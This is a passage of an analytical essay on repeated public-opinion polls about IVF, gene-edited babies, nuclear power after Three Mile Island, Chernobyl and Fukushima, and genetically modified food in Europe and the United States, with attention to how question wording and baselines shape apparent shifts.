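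The documentary went out in prime time between two popular programmes, according to *Looking into the Test Tube*. The *Daily Mail* gave it a warm preview, and the *Guardian*'s critic had only mild complaints about its style. When a New York station showed it the following year, the *New York Times* reviewer dismissed the moral controversy as baseless. There is no record of what viewers thought. *‘The men who made the breakthrough’* points out that researchers have seldom studied the British media's part in the history of IVF.

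The coverage is a plausible reason for the approval, but the polls can't confirm it, because both were of Americans and most of the evidence about coverage concerns British newspapers. American coverage seems to have been more mixed. *Time* put the birth on its cover and *Newsweek* called the baby's first yell "a cry heard round the brave new world", while opponents of IVF warned of eugenic experiments and the Browns received hate mail. If coverage had a large effect, Britons would probably have been more in favour of IVF than Americans, but testing that would require a British poll from the same month with the same question.

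The contract and the medical tests show that everybody involved knew the baby's health would decide how people received IVF. Brown writes in her autobiography that it is hard to tell what would have become of the method if she had been born with a disability. The 63% of American women who wanted more testing first were worried about that possibility, and a single healthy child could not have ruled it out.

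### Twenty years of the same question in Australia

The best evidence on attitudes after the first births comes from Australia, where the polling company Roy Morgan asked about IVF in 14 surveys between July 1981 and November 2001. In each survey, interviewers visited about 1,000 people and asked whether they approved of "the test-tube baby method or IVF program" for helping married couples who couldn't have children.

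In 1981, 77% approved of IVF. Approval fell by 8 points the next year, possibly because of publicity about doctors discarding surplus embryos. If the first two surveys had samples of about 1,000 like the others, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than 4 or 5 points, so the fall was probably real. Approval later recovered and was 86% in 2001. Support for covering IVF through health insurance rose from 70% in 1981 to 79% in 2000.

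The Australian polls form a trend series, and they support the idea that familiarity increases approval, though only modestly. Approval of IVF rose 9 points over twenty years. It averaged 75% across the surveys from 1982 to 1997, slightly below the first reading, and 86% across those from 2000 and 2001. By then nearly two in every hundred Australian babies were conceived through IVF, so millions of people must have known a family that had used it. Many other things changed in Australia over the same period, so we can't tell from the polls how much of the rise came from use of the technology.

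Like the American evidence, the Australian series includes no opinions from before IVF had been shown to work, because it began a year after the country's first IVF birth. The 77% in the first survey may mean that a successful demonstration quickly won people over, or that few people had ever objected.

### American opinion in 2024

IVF became a political issue again in the United States in February 2024, when the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos were legally children and clinics there faced liability. That June, AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) found that 62% of 1,088 adults favoured protecting access, with support at 77% among Democrats and 56% among Republicans. In May, Gallup had found that 82% considered IVF morally acceptable, according to Baptist News Global.

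Neither the AP-NORC result nor the 82% can be soundly compared with Gallup's 60% from 1978, for the same reason that the polls of 1969 and 1978 cannot be compared with each other: the questions differed. AP-NORC asked about protecting access, the 82% came from a question about moral acceptability, and the 1978 poll asked about a single operation that the interviewer had just described. Comparing them anyway would suggest that Americans have scarcely moved in 46 years if the AP-NORC result is used, or that they have moved by 22 points if the 82% is used. AP-NORC also let people say that they neither favoured nor opposed, as nearly half of independents did, which by itself would lower the share in favour.

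A division that Harris found in 1978 seems to have lasted. Many Americans accept IVF but are uneasy about what happens to unused embryos. In Gallup's 2024 survey, 82% thought IVF morally acceptable and 49% thought the same of destroying the embryos. The anti-abortion group Live Action takes this gap as proof that a third of the public doesn't understand what IVF involves. That may be true of some people, but others may know that clinics destroy embryos and accept the treatment anyway, or think that clinics could avoid it. Many people still have no settled view on destroying embryos. When AP-NORC asked about a law against it, 4 in 10 took neither side. Gallup also found a split by education on giving embryos legal protection, which 51% of people with no education beyond high school favoured and most college graduates opposed.

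### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. As in the summer of 1978, a method that most people knew only as a proposal had produced living children. But other scientists condemned He almost at once for taking an unjustified risk with the girls' health, and no newspaper celebrated a proven healthy baby. Bailey's prediction covers genetic changes that have become "safe and effective", so he would not expect these births to win people over.

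The polls taken beforehand disagreed. A January 2016 poll by the health-news site STAT and Harvard's school of public health found that most Americans favoured gene therapy for patients with serious diseases but largely opposed editing the genes of unborn babies, even to reduce the risk of serious disease (STAT and Harvard, 2016). Respondents split almost evenly on government funding for research into such editing. In *Americans say no to 'designer babies'*, Begley (2016) called the public's views mixed and apparently not firm. Yet in 2017 The Conversation reported that a majority generally accepted gene editing to prevent a child from inheriting certain diseases. It also reported that nearly 69% of Americans had heard or read little or nothing about gene editing.

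A writer could use the same "after" poll to conclude that He's announcement made people more favourable, by comparing it with the 2016 survey, or that the announcement turned them against the idea, by comparing it with the surveys behind the 2017 report. Only a pollster who repeated one of the earlier questions word for word could tell which way opinion moved.

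## Repeated polls: nuclear power in the United States

American pollsters have asked the same questions about nuclear power many times, whereas no known poll put the same question about IVF to Americans before and after Louise Brown's birth. The firms Harris and Cambridge Reports began asking in the mid-1970s whether the country should build more nuclear plants, and Gallup, CBS and Pew have run their own series. Together these polls span the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. They all show opinion turning against nuclear power after Three Mile Island, but they differ on how far it turned and whether the later accidents had much effect.

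### Bombs first, then power stations

Most Americans learned that nuclear energy worked when the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. That October, nearly 70% thought nobody should ever use atomic weapons again, according to the National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?* But in another 1945 poll, 48% thought industry would put atomic power to everyday use within ten years, and 26% didn't know, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, which draws on the Roper Center's archive of old polls. Researchers were more interested in the weapon, and Eberhart (1947) reported a study of American opinion about the bomb and its effect on attitudes to international relations.

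The first American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened in the late 1950s. In a 1957 poll, 20% of Americans thought nuclear power was almost sure to bring great benefits, 56% thought it could help if people learned to use it wisely, and 14% were doubtful. By 1964, 45% expected it to be a benefit to mankind and 28% a curse. HuffPost describes the public as slightly more reserved in 1964, but most people in 1957 chose a cautious middle answer, and some of them might well have said "curse" if they had been given only two options. These polls therefore can't show whether the first working plants won people over or put them off. *The two faces of nuclear energy*, a paper from an industry body, the Council for Energy Awareness, traces images of both promise and peril through five decades of polls and finds that people fit new information into those images.

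### The Harris series around Three Mile Island

From 1975, Harris asked national samples whether they favoured or opposed building more nuclear plants in the United States. The full results are in *Nuclear Power and the Public* (Rankin, Melber and colleagues, 1981), a review for the US Department of Energy that covers some 230 surveys.

| Harris survey | Favour | Oppose | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
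| March 1975 | 63% | 19% | 44 |
| August 1978 | 57% | 31% | 26 |
| April 1979 (lowest of three) | 44% | 43% | 1 |
| August 1979 | 56% | 37% | 19 |
| November 1979 | 42% | 47% | −5 |
| January 1980 | 51% | 37% | 14 |
| November 1980 | 47% | 47% | 0 |
| March 1981 | 47% | 42% | 5 |

According to *Resources*, supporters' lead recovered as the accident left the headlines, then dipped when the presidential Kemeny Commission reported in late October. Twice that autumn, opponents outnumbered supporters. *Resources* gives a lead of 12 points for January 1980, two fewer than the table.

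Persistence is the percentage of the initial loss that remains at a later date. On Resources' figure for January 1980, 14 of the 25 points that Harris's lead had lost were still missing, so 56% of the shift had lasted nine months.

This figure depends heavily on the month chosen. In August 1979, only 7 points were still missing, which gives 28%. In November, 31 points were missing, more than the original loss, which gives 124%. Averaging the eleven surveys from August 1979 to March 1981 is safer. Their mean lead was about 8 points, so about 18 of the 25 points lost, or a little over 70%, had not come back. Rankin and colleagues found no significant trend after the accident, so the rebound to 19 points was probably a temporary high and not the start of a full recovery.

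The size of the initial loss is uncertain too. Harris ran three surveys in April 1979, which gave leads of 10, 2 and 1, and the 25-point fall uses the lowest. Its "before" poll was seven months old at the time of the accident. Cambridge Reports asked almost the same question every quarter, so its baseline was more recent. In its polls, the lead fell 23 points, from 18 in March 1979 to −5 in June. It rose to 5 in December, leaving 13 points, or 57%, of the loss.

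In both series, opposition rose more than support fell. Between the average of the Harris surveys before the accident and the average afterwards, support fell by 7 points, opposition rose by 16 and the undecided share fell by 8. Poortinga and Pidgeon's work on trust would predict this, since they found that bad news affects people in the middle most. But each survey interviewed different people, so nobody knows how many undecided people became opponents. Some supporters may have become undecided while more of the undecided became opponents.

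Both men and women turned against nuclear power after the accident, but women did so much more sharply. Two years later, men's views had almost returned to where they started and women's had not, according to Rankin and colleagues. Most of the lasting change was therefore among women. The gap remained in 2012, when Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* reported support of 72% among men and 42% among women.

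### Had opinion already turned?

*Resources* suggests that the lasting reaction was mild partly because people had begun to turn against nuclear power before the accident. Its best evidence comes from a question about having a nuclear plant in one's own community. In October 1978 Harris found 56% opposed and 35% in favour, a sharp reversal of its earlier results. CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated the question shortly after the accident and found virtually no change.

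A longer series on local plants shows the same early decline, but also a large change afterwards. Survey firms working for one sponsor asked people whether a new nuclear plant in their area would be all right with them. Opposition grew by 9 points in the three years before the accident, from 32% in 1975 to 41% in August 1978, and by 22 points in the two years around it, reaching 63% by June 1980. That seems to contradict the CBS result, but the sponsor had changed polling firms in the meantime, which could account for part of the jump.

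The evidence on new plants in general is more ambiguous. Rankin and colleagues fitted one line to the Harris results from before the accident and another to the Cambridge results, and neither had a significant slope. However, Harris had only six readings. In one of them, from April 1976, supporters' lead fell to 9 points, and three months later it was back at 39. Cambridge found no similar dip that month, and Rankin and colleagues suspect a sampling fluke, although three engineers had recently left General Electric's reactor division to campaign against nuclear power.

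Excluding the April 1976 reading, the Harris lead fell with each poll, from 44 points to 39, 34, 30 and then 26. A straight line through those five figures gives a lead of about 20 points in January 1980, which suggests that about 6 of the 14 points lost would have been lost without the accident. But five readings are few for estimating a trend, and Cambridge's lead was higher in late 1977 than in late 1975. Some of Harris's decline could also come from changes in the questionnaires, since several early ones dealt only with nuclear power, whereas Cambridge asked about it among many other energy topics. The company Ebasco Services released one of those early Harris surveys, according to *Survey II of public and leadership attitudes toward nuclear power development*.

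### Safety ratings and forty points of wording

People rated existing plants as hardly less safe at first, though their ratings should have fallen if the accident turned them against new plants by frightening them. In October 1978, 64% told Harris that nuclear plants were "very safe" or "somewhat safe", and a week after the accident 67% did. The share who thought them unsafe rose from 28% to 30%, and the "very safe" share fell from 26% to 21%.

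Other answers in Harris's surveys changed substantially between September 1978 and April 1979. The share who believed that a plant could fail and cause a massive nuclear explosion rose from 41% to 66%, and the share who believed that a major radiation leak could kill large numbers of people rose from 68% to 84%. People could apparently think a catastrophe possible and still call the plants "somewhat safe", perhaps because they thought it unlikely.

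The safety rating may also have fallen later. In January 1980 the research institute Resources for the Future put Harris's question to its own sample, and 55% called the plants safe while 38% called them unsafe. This was less favorable to the industry than either Harris result, but the institute's methods may have differed from Harris's. Harris had also changed its own method in 1979, when its interviewers stopped recording the volunteered answer "dangerous".

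The accident did make people sensitive to any mention of safety in the question. Resources found a 40-point range across differently worded questions. At one extreme, 67% to 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions had been answered. At the other, only 21% to 26% objected to the government licensing more plants if it insisted on better safety standards. These answers were consistent, because many respondents would accept nuclear plants if somebody made them safe, and they said yes when the question included that condition.

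Poll results also depended on the number of options offered. In January 1980, 51% of Harris's sample favoured building more plants. Resources for the Future offered three options in a poll the same month, and Rankin and colleagues report that 23% chose building more plants, 47% operating only the existing ones and 20% closing them all. Many of the people Harris counted as supporters of new plants seem to have been content with the existing ones.

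### Why the series disagree

Other organisations' figures give quite different impressions of the same accident. Gallup asked whether operations should be cut back until stricter rules were in place, and whether people would oppose a plant in their area. The CBS figures are from Ramana's *Nuclear power and the public* (2011).

| Series | Measure | Before | Just after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
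| Harris | Favour more plants | 57% (Aug 1978) | 44% (Apr 1979) | 51% (Jan 1980) |
| Cambridge | Favour more plants | 50% (Mar 1979) | 39% (June 1979) | 45% (Dec 1979) |
| CBS | Favour more plants | 69% (1977) | 46% (1979) | 34% (1986) |
| Gallup | Cut back operations | 40% (1976) | 66% (1979) | 55% (1980) |
| Gallup | Against a local plant | 45% (1976) | 60% (1979) | 73% (1986) |
| Harris | Plants are unsafe | 28% (Oct 1978) | 30% (Apr 1979) | not given |

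CBS compares 1979 with 1977 and Gallup compares it with 1976, so both count any change in opinion before the accident as an effect of it. Gallup's question about local plants shows a 15-point rise in opposition, but Harris had already found a majority against local plants six months before the accident. The CBS baseline also looks high, since Harris found 59% in favour in May 1977 and Cambridge's readings that year ranged from 51% to 58%. The CBS figure for 1979 fits the other two series well, so the polls differ mainly in how popular they show nuclear power to have been before the accident.

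The questions also covered measures of different severity. In April 1979, 66% agreed in Gallup's poll to cutting back until the rules improved, a mild demand that seemed sensible after an accident, whereas only 40% told Harris that they approved of closing all plants until the government knew more about the risks. Across nine surveys in 1979 and 1980, only 13% to 25% would have shut every plant permanently. In 1980, Maine voters rejected a proposal to close the state's only reactor.

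People without an opinion account for some of the rest. The "no opinion" share in Gallup's cut-back question fell from 26% to 10% between 1976 and 1979, a drop more than half the size of the 26-point rise in the demand for cuts. A pollster who left out the undecided would have found a smaller change.

The series agree better on how much of the shift lasted. By January 1980, 15 of the 26 points on Gallup's cut-back question remained (58%), compared with 56% for Harris and 57% for Cambridge. This doesn't apply much beyond that winter, but the results are surprisingly close given how different the three firms' questions were. A fair estimate is that a bit more than half of the shift remained after nine months. Rankin and colleagues also list a Gallup reading for June 1979 that would mean the whole shift had vanished within ten weeks. All three of its figures are identical to those for 1976,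 so it is probably a copying error.

### Chernobyl

The reactor explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was the worst nuclear accident the world had seen. That June, Gallup found that 66% of Americans favoured cutting back operations at nuclear plants, the same share as after Three Mile Island. CBS found that support for building more plants had fallen to 34%. HuffPost reports that 62% opposed building more, the first time a majority had done so, and describes the shift as long-lasting.

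The American sociologist Eugene Rosa, who analysed 26 years of polls, disagrees and thinks Chernobyl had little effect. In IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, he says that opinion was about evenly divided after Three Mile Island and that opposition then grew strongly in the early 1980s, before Chernobyl. He found that much of the change correlated with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe.

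The Gallup and CBS figures can't show when opinion changed, because their previous readings were six or seven years old. The fall in the CBS series from 46% to 34% could have happened in a week in 1986 or gradually from 1979. Only a series with a reading from shortly before the Chernobyl explosion could show which. Rosa had more frequent data, so his dating of the change deserves more weight. His explanation is weaker, because two trends can rise together without one causing the other.

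If Rosa is right about the timing, Americans reacted more to Three Mile Island, which killed nobody, than to Chernobyl, which was far worse. Slovic's idea of signal value predicts this, because people learn less from a later accident than from the first. Americans may also have thought that a Soviet reactor had nothing to do with theirs. These polls can't separate the two explanations.

In November 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, a Cambridge poll asked Americans to think about all the energy sources available for large-scale use. About 52% called nuclear power "not good, but realistic", and the rest split evenly between calling it good and calling it bad.

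### Fukushima

Ramana cites a 2008 CBS poll in which 57% of Americans favoured new reactors, which contradicts his statement that a majority had consistently opposed them since the 1980s. Since 1994, Gallup has asked whether people favour nuclear energy "as one of the ways to provide electricity". Support reached a record 62% in 2010.

A tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. Gallup had finished its annual survey a few days earlier and found 57% in favour of nuclear power. A year later it asked 1,024 people the same question, and again 57% were in favour. The share who thought nuclear plants were safe changed by no more than a point or two.

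Polls taken in the weeks after the accident had found a fall in support. Support for increased use of nuclear power went from 47% in October 2010 to 39% in Pew's survey of 17–20 March, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Public Support for Nuclear Power Falls Amid Japan Crisis* (2011). If both samples had about 1,000 people, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 5 points. CBS recorded a bigger drop, from 57% to 43%, but its earlier poll was from 2008. The same news report compares Pew's 39% with Gallup's 62% from 2010, which makes the fall look larger because Gallup had asked about using nuclear power at all and Pew about using more of it.

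Support for nuclear power probably dropped by perhaps 8 points after the Fukushima accident and recovered within a year. Gallup's surveys were twelve months apart, so they can't show how far support fell. Pew measured the fall and Gallup the recovery, so we can't calculate how much of the drop persisted, as we can for Three Mile Island. But Gallup got identical results just before the accident and a year after it, which makes a lasting effect unlikely.

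Gallup found that support fell from 57% in 2012 to 44% in 2016, without another accident. In 2016, 54% were opposed, the only majority against nuclear power in the series. The 13-point fall was larger than the one Pew measured after Fukushima. Gallup attributes it mainly to cheap and plentiful oil and gas, which made a risky alternative seem unnecessary. Without the 2012 survey, a writer could have blamed Fukushima for the fall from 57% before the accident to 44% in 2016.

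### Support in 2025 and 2026

Support has since returned almost to its peak. In March 2025, 61% favoured using nuclear energy, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) found 59% in favour of more plants, up from 43% in 2020. Support rose by 16 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. The gap between men (74%) and women (44%) has not narrowed.

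The 2026 figures look lower because the questions changed. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 46% of respondents in March wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power. This can't be compared directly with the earlier 61%, because respondents could also choose "the same emphasis", and 26% did. The 46% is a record for this question, up from 39% in 2021. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats want the government to encourage nuclear production, up from 42% and 32% in 2022.

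Most Americans still don't want a nuclear plant nearby. In Gallup (2026), 53% opposed one in their area and 45% were in favour, compared with 63% and 34% in 2001. It is hard to say how much of this opposition is specific to nuclear power. Rankin and colleagues pointed out in 1981 that people might object to any industrial plant within five miles of home, and suggested asking about a smelter or a steel mill for comparison. Gallup now has a similar comparison, in which seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, a larger share than oppose a nuclear plant.

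The long record counts against the idea that familiarity alone increases support. Nearly all the reactors now running in the United States started up in the 1970s and 1980s, and the number in operation peaked at 111 in 1990. Opposition grew over the same years. The approval of the 2020s followed two decades in which the number of reactors fell. Familiarity may increase support among people who live near a plant. In the 1970s they were more favourable than the general public, but many of them may have depended on the plant for work.

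### Energy prices, cost and weapons

Other things were changing when the accidents happened, and the price and supply of energy seem to matter almost as much as safety. Rankin and colleagues used a June 1980 national survey to estimate how strongly each of several beliefs predicted whether a person would accept a nuclear plant within five miles, holding the others constant. Worry about safety had the largest weight, at 0.28, followed by the belief that America needed nuclear plants to free itself from Arab oil, at 0.22. The belief that nuclear electricity was cheaper had a weight of 0.10, and worry about waste had a weight of 0.08.

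That ranking makes the persistence figure for Three Mile Island harder to interpret, because there was an oil shortage in the summer after the accident. The share of Americans who thought nuclear plants necessary to escape dependence on Arab oil rose from 48% in 1978 to 58% in July 1979, then fell to 50% a year later. Harris's lead peaked in August 1979, just after that concern was highest. Some of the recovery may have come from worry about oil rather than from people forgetting the accident, in which case the damage lasted longer than the August figure implies.

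People's views of the cost of nuclear power also worsened. In 1978, 46% thought nuclear electricity was cheaper than electricity from a regular plant. In July 1979, after the accident, 44% still did, but by June 1980 only 34% did. The timing suggests that something other than the accident caused the drop. Because this belief had little effect on overall support, the drop can't have changed support by much.

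Fear of nuclear weapons could affect support for reactors if people confuse the two. *Nuclear Cognition*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, argues that they often do. Some polls support this. In April 1979, 36% of respondents told CBS that an accident at a nuclear plant could cause an explosion with a mushroom cloud like Hiroshima's, and in January 1980, 52% gave a similar answer to Resources for the Future. A reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb, but for people who thought it could, the arms build-up of the early 1980s would have been a reason to worry about the local power station. This makes Rosa's correlation more plausible but doesn't prove it.

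The recent rise in support may have other causes. In a Pew Research Center poll, 40% of those who favoured more plants gave as their main reason that nuclear power is clean or low in carbon, while 44% of opponents mentioned safety. But concern about the climate can't explain why Republicans warmed to nuclear power as much as Democrats did, since Republicans turned against wind and solar over the same years. Gallup suggests that high inflation since 2021 played a part. Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm with links to the nuclear industry, finds that people who see energy as a more serious problem are more likely to favour nuclear power. The war with Iran, which had raised petrol prices by March 2026, is a less likely cause, because most of the increase in support came earlier and Gallup found no significant rise in Americans' worries about energy after the fighting began.

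## Repeated surveys across countries: genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food, which comes from plants or microbes whose genes scientists have altered, reached shops in the mid-1990s. Millions of people ate it without any accident like Three Mile Island, yet the share of Europeans who wanted to encourage it fell from 50% in 1996 to 26% in 2010. The European Commission tracked this fall in its Eurobarometer surveys, asking people in every member state similar questions. Unlike the American polls on nuclear power, these surveys allow comparison between countries, so an explanation for the fall has to fit Greece and Denmark as well as Britain.

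### Tomatoes, soya beans and potatoes

In May 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the Flavr Savr, a tomato that the Californian company Calgene had modified to stay firm as it ripened. Three days later it was on sale in a local supermarket, with a label and bright-red brochures promising "Summertime Taste", according to Invention & Technology's *The Growth Of Genetically Modified Foods*. From the label and brochures, shoppers could see what they were buying and why they might want it.

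In 1996 American exporters began shipping soya beans to Europe that included a variety genetically modified to survive weedkiller. The beans went into processed food, usually without a label, and the modification benefited farmers. Gaskell thinks the lack of labels, which left people no choice, was the public's crucial concern.

A run of alarming news followed, little of it about products on sale. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. One British newspaper celebrated "The World's first" in a headline, but within a day newspapers were writing of "Hitler's dream", and within three days they were discussing eugenics and designer babies. In June 1998 Prince Charles wrote in the *Daily Telegraph* that he would not eat GM food. That August the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his experiments. The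 Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, objected that no journal had accepted the work by February 1999, as GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GM crops, acknowledges. *The Lancet* published the study later that year, and its editor called the data "preliminary and nongeneralisable", according to a news report on the site of IATP, an American farm-policy institute.

In early 1999 British newspapers campaigned against "Frankenstein foods", supermarkets dropped GM ingredients and the European Union stopped approving new GM products. Unlike the Three Mile Island accident, these events did not demonstrate harm from the technology. Pusztai's laboratory results on GM potatoes were disputed, and the potatoes were not on sale.

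### What the Eurobarometers asked

The Commission ran surveys on biotechnology in 1991, 1993, 1996, 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2010. Interviewers questioned a random sample of about 1,000 people in each country. From 1996 to 2005 they asked Gaskell's four questions about each use of biotechnology, including whether it "should be encouraged", and they asked that one again in 2010. The table shows the percentage who agreed that GM food should be encouraged, leaving out people who answered "don't know". The EU averages come from *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim, 2020) and cover 15 countries up to 2002, 25 in 2005 and 27 in 2010.

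| | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU average | 50 | 39 | 42 | 32 | 26 |
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| Finland | 65 | 57 | 56 | 38 | 30 |
| Netherlands | 59 | 53 | 52 | 27 | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Denmark | 33 | 33 | 35 | 31 | 32 |
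| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |

Between 1996 and 1999 support fell by 28 points in Greece and by 15 in Britain and France, far more than chance would produce. It did not fall in Denmark and Austria, where it was already low. By 2002 average support had recovered 3 of the 11 points it had lost. It then fell again, by more than it had the first time.

The second fall is harder to interpret because the description of GM food changed. In 1999 interviewers described it as "using modern biotechnology in the production of foods", for example to add protein, extend shelf life or change the taste. In 2005 they described it as changing plants or micro-organisms "by altering their genes", for example to resist disease or grow faster. The 2005 description mentions genes, and its examples have less direct benefit for shoppers.

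*Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) gives a rough measure of how much such a change in wording matters. The 2005 survey asked half the sample whether "biotechnology" would improve life over the next 20 years and the other half whether "genetic engineering" would. Optimism was 8 points higher for "biotechnology". If the 2002 interviewers still used the older description of GM food, the new description could account for much of the 10-point fall between 2002 and 2005. It can't explain the fall before 1999, or the further decline between 2005 and 2010, when the description hardly changed.

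The level of support also depends on whom the researchers count. In 2005, 27% of all respondents wanted to encourage GM food, compared with 32% of those with an opinion. Support was 42% among the "decided public", the people whose four answers fitted one of three common patterns, who made up only about half the sample.

Counting only the decided public also makes the rise in opposition in the late 1990s look larger. Gaskell reports that opponents rose from 39% of the decided public in 1996 to 53% in 1999. As a share of everyone interviewed, they rose from 20% to 24%, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. Most of the change came from people who stopped giving consistently favourable answers but did not start giving consistently hostile ones. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, opposition to nuclear power rose more than support fell.

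### Medicine kept its support

Support for medicines made with genetically modified bacteria fell only slightly, which suggests that the alarm was not about altering genes as such. The next table gives the share of the decided public who supported each use, whether or not they thought it risky.

| Use | 1996 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests for inherited disease | 94% | 92% |
| Medicines from modified bacteria | 91% | 87% |
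| Crops that resist insects | 79% | 67% |
| GM food | 61% | 47% |

Europeans' support for genetically modified food fell by 14 points and their support for medicines by 4, so Agence France Presse (2000) was wrong to report that they had become wary of medical uses "as much as" of novel foods. But confidence in the medicines did slip, as the agency reported. The share of people who supported them and saw no risk in them fell from 48% to 40%, and many of those who left this group seem to have become supporters who did see a risk.

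The gap persisted. Gaskell and colleagues report that in 2005, 80% of people with a settled opinion supported gene therapy, which treats disease by intervening in a patient's genes. Nanowerk's *Europeans and biotechnologies in 2010* (2010) reports that 64% of all respondents approved of it in 2010. The lower figure is not evidence of a decline, because it counts undecided respondents in the total.

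Optimism about biotechnology as a whole recovered while support for GM food went on falling. In 1991, 50% of Europeans expected biotechnology to improve their lives. The share fell to 41% in 1999, rose to 52% in 2005 and was 53% in 2010. A survey that asked only about biotechnology would have missed the decline in support for GM food.

### Is usefulness a condition of support?

Besides the lack of usefulness that Gaskell stressed, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2000), in *Biotechnology and the European public*, concluded from the 1999 survey that real moral difficulties make people unwilling to accept a technology's risks. In a later paper, Gaskell's group argued that the missing benefit mattered more than the risk. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, sorted the same respondents by whether they thought that GM food would "bring benefits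 to many people" and that it posed a risk to future generations:

- 62% saw a risk and no benefit, and 83% of these opposed GM food.
- 18% saw both, and 52% of these wanted to encourage it.
- 14% saw a benefit and no risk, and 81% of these wanted to encourage it.
- 6% saw neither.

The researchers think that most of the 62% simply rejected a product that seemed to have no point, rather than weighing its risks against its benefits. Reassurance about the risk should win over many people who do weigh the two. In group discussions in ten countries, people had asked why anyone would modify food when the shops were already full. A statistical model of the survey answers also gave perceived usefulness about twice the weight of perceived risk. Like Gaskell's earlier analysis, though, the model can't show whether the dislike came before these perceptions.

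Later surveys complicate the finding. When the researchers ran a similar analysis in 2010 with new questions, perceived safety was the strongest predictor of support, ahead of benefit. In the 2005 survey, 56% of people said they would buy GM food if it was healthier and 51% if it contained less pesticide residue, but only 36% if it was cheaper. So a benefit to the shopper does seem to make people more willing to buy GM food, as long as it concerns health. But the products were hypothetical, and people may understate how much they care about price.

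The best test comes from the 2010 survey, which described two hypothetical apples. Interviewers explained that growers could use less pesticide if apple trees carried a gene for disease resistance. The gene came from another species, such as a bacterium or an animal, in the first apple and from a wild crab apple in the second. Nanowerk reports that 33% supported the first apple and 55% the second, compared with 27% for GM food in general. Both apples offered the same benefit, so the 22-point difference between them most likely arose because a gene from another species seemed unnatural. The promise of less pesticide may explain why support for the first apple was 6 points higher than for GM food in general.

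This fits the 1999 survey, in which half of the outright supporters of GM food agreed that it threatened the natural order. The pattern is not the same everywhere, though. In a study by Lusk and Rozan, about 77% of American consumers accepted the transfer of a gene from the same plant, and at most 38% of French consumers did, according to *Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments?*

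### The United States

Americans ate far more GM food than Europeans, and most took little notice of it. *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that soon after 2000, modified seed produced over half of the country's soya beans and a quarter of its corn. *Consumer Concerns About Biotechnology* (Hallman, 2000) lists polls in which the share of Americans who had heard or read little or almost nothing about biotechnology was 63% in 1987, 50% in 1999 (Gallup) and 55% in 2000 (an industry-backed poll). The questions differed slightly, but awareness did not rise greatly.

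The science journalist Paul Raeburn wondered why Europeans were protesting when there was "scarcely a whisper of concern" in America. Raeburn (2013) writes that American reactions began to resemble European ones in May 1999, when the journal *Nature* published a short letter reporting that pollen from GM corn could harm monarch butterfly caterpillars. The polls on awareness don't show this change, although a public can become more worried without becoming better informed.

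In 2002, European and American opinion on genetically modified food differed less than the protests would suggest. Pew Research Center's *Broad Opposition to Genetically Modified Foods* reports a survey that asked whether altering some fruits and vegetables is good because it raises yields, feeds more people and helps the environment, or bad because it could hurt health and the environment. In the survey, 89% of the French, 81% of Germans and 74% of Italians chose "bad", as did 55% of Americans, although few Americans acted on their opposition.

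The wording probably raised the figure everywhere. Only 10% of the French chose "good", yet in that year's Eurobarometer 28% of the French who had an opinion wanted to encourage GM food. Some of the American answers must also be pseudo-opinions. The Cultural Cognition Project, the research group behind the nanotechnology experiment, goes further and considers general surveys of GM food risks in the United States invalid, because in its view ordinary Americans have no opinion about GM food and simply eat it "in humongous quantities". That is a strong conclusion, but it is a reason not to treat either the 55% or the earlier silence as a settled judgement.

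The American experience doesn't support the idea that people come to approve of a technology as they get used to it, because people can't get used to GM food if they don't know they are eating it. The modified soya beans were also no more useful to American shoppers than to European ones, so the lack of benefit to shoppers can explain why Europeans preferred GM medicine to GM food, but not why they reacted more strongly than Americans.

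### Testing the explanations

Gaskell and many others blame bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. In March 1996, after years of reassurance, the British government admitted that eating infected beef had probably killed people. The crisis taught Europeans to distrust officials who called food safe, and the timing is right for Britain. Gaskell and colleagues calculate an index of optimism about biotechnology that leaves out the "don't know" answers:

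index = 100 × (improve − worse) / (improve + no effect + worse)

In 2005, for instance, 52% expected biotechnology to improve life, 13% expected no effect and 12% expected it to make life worse, which gives an index of 100 × (52 − 12)/(52 + 13 + 12), or 52. In Britain the index fell from 47 in 1993 to 26 in 1996 and 5 in 1999.

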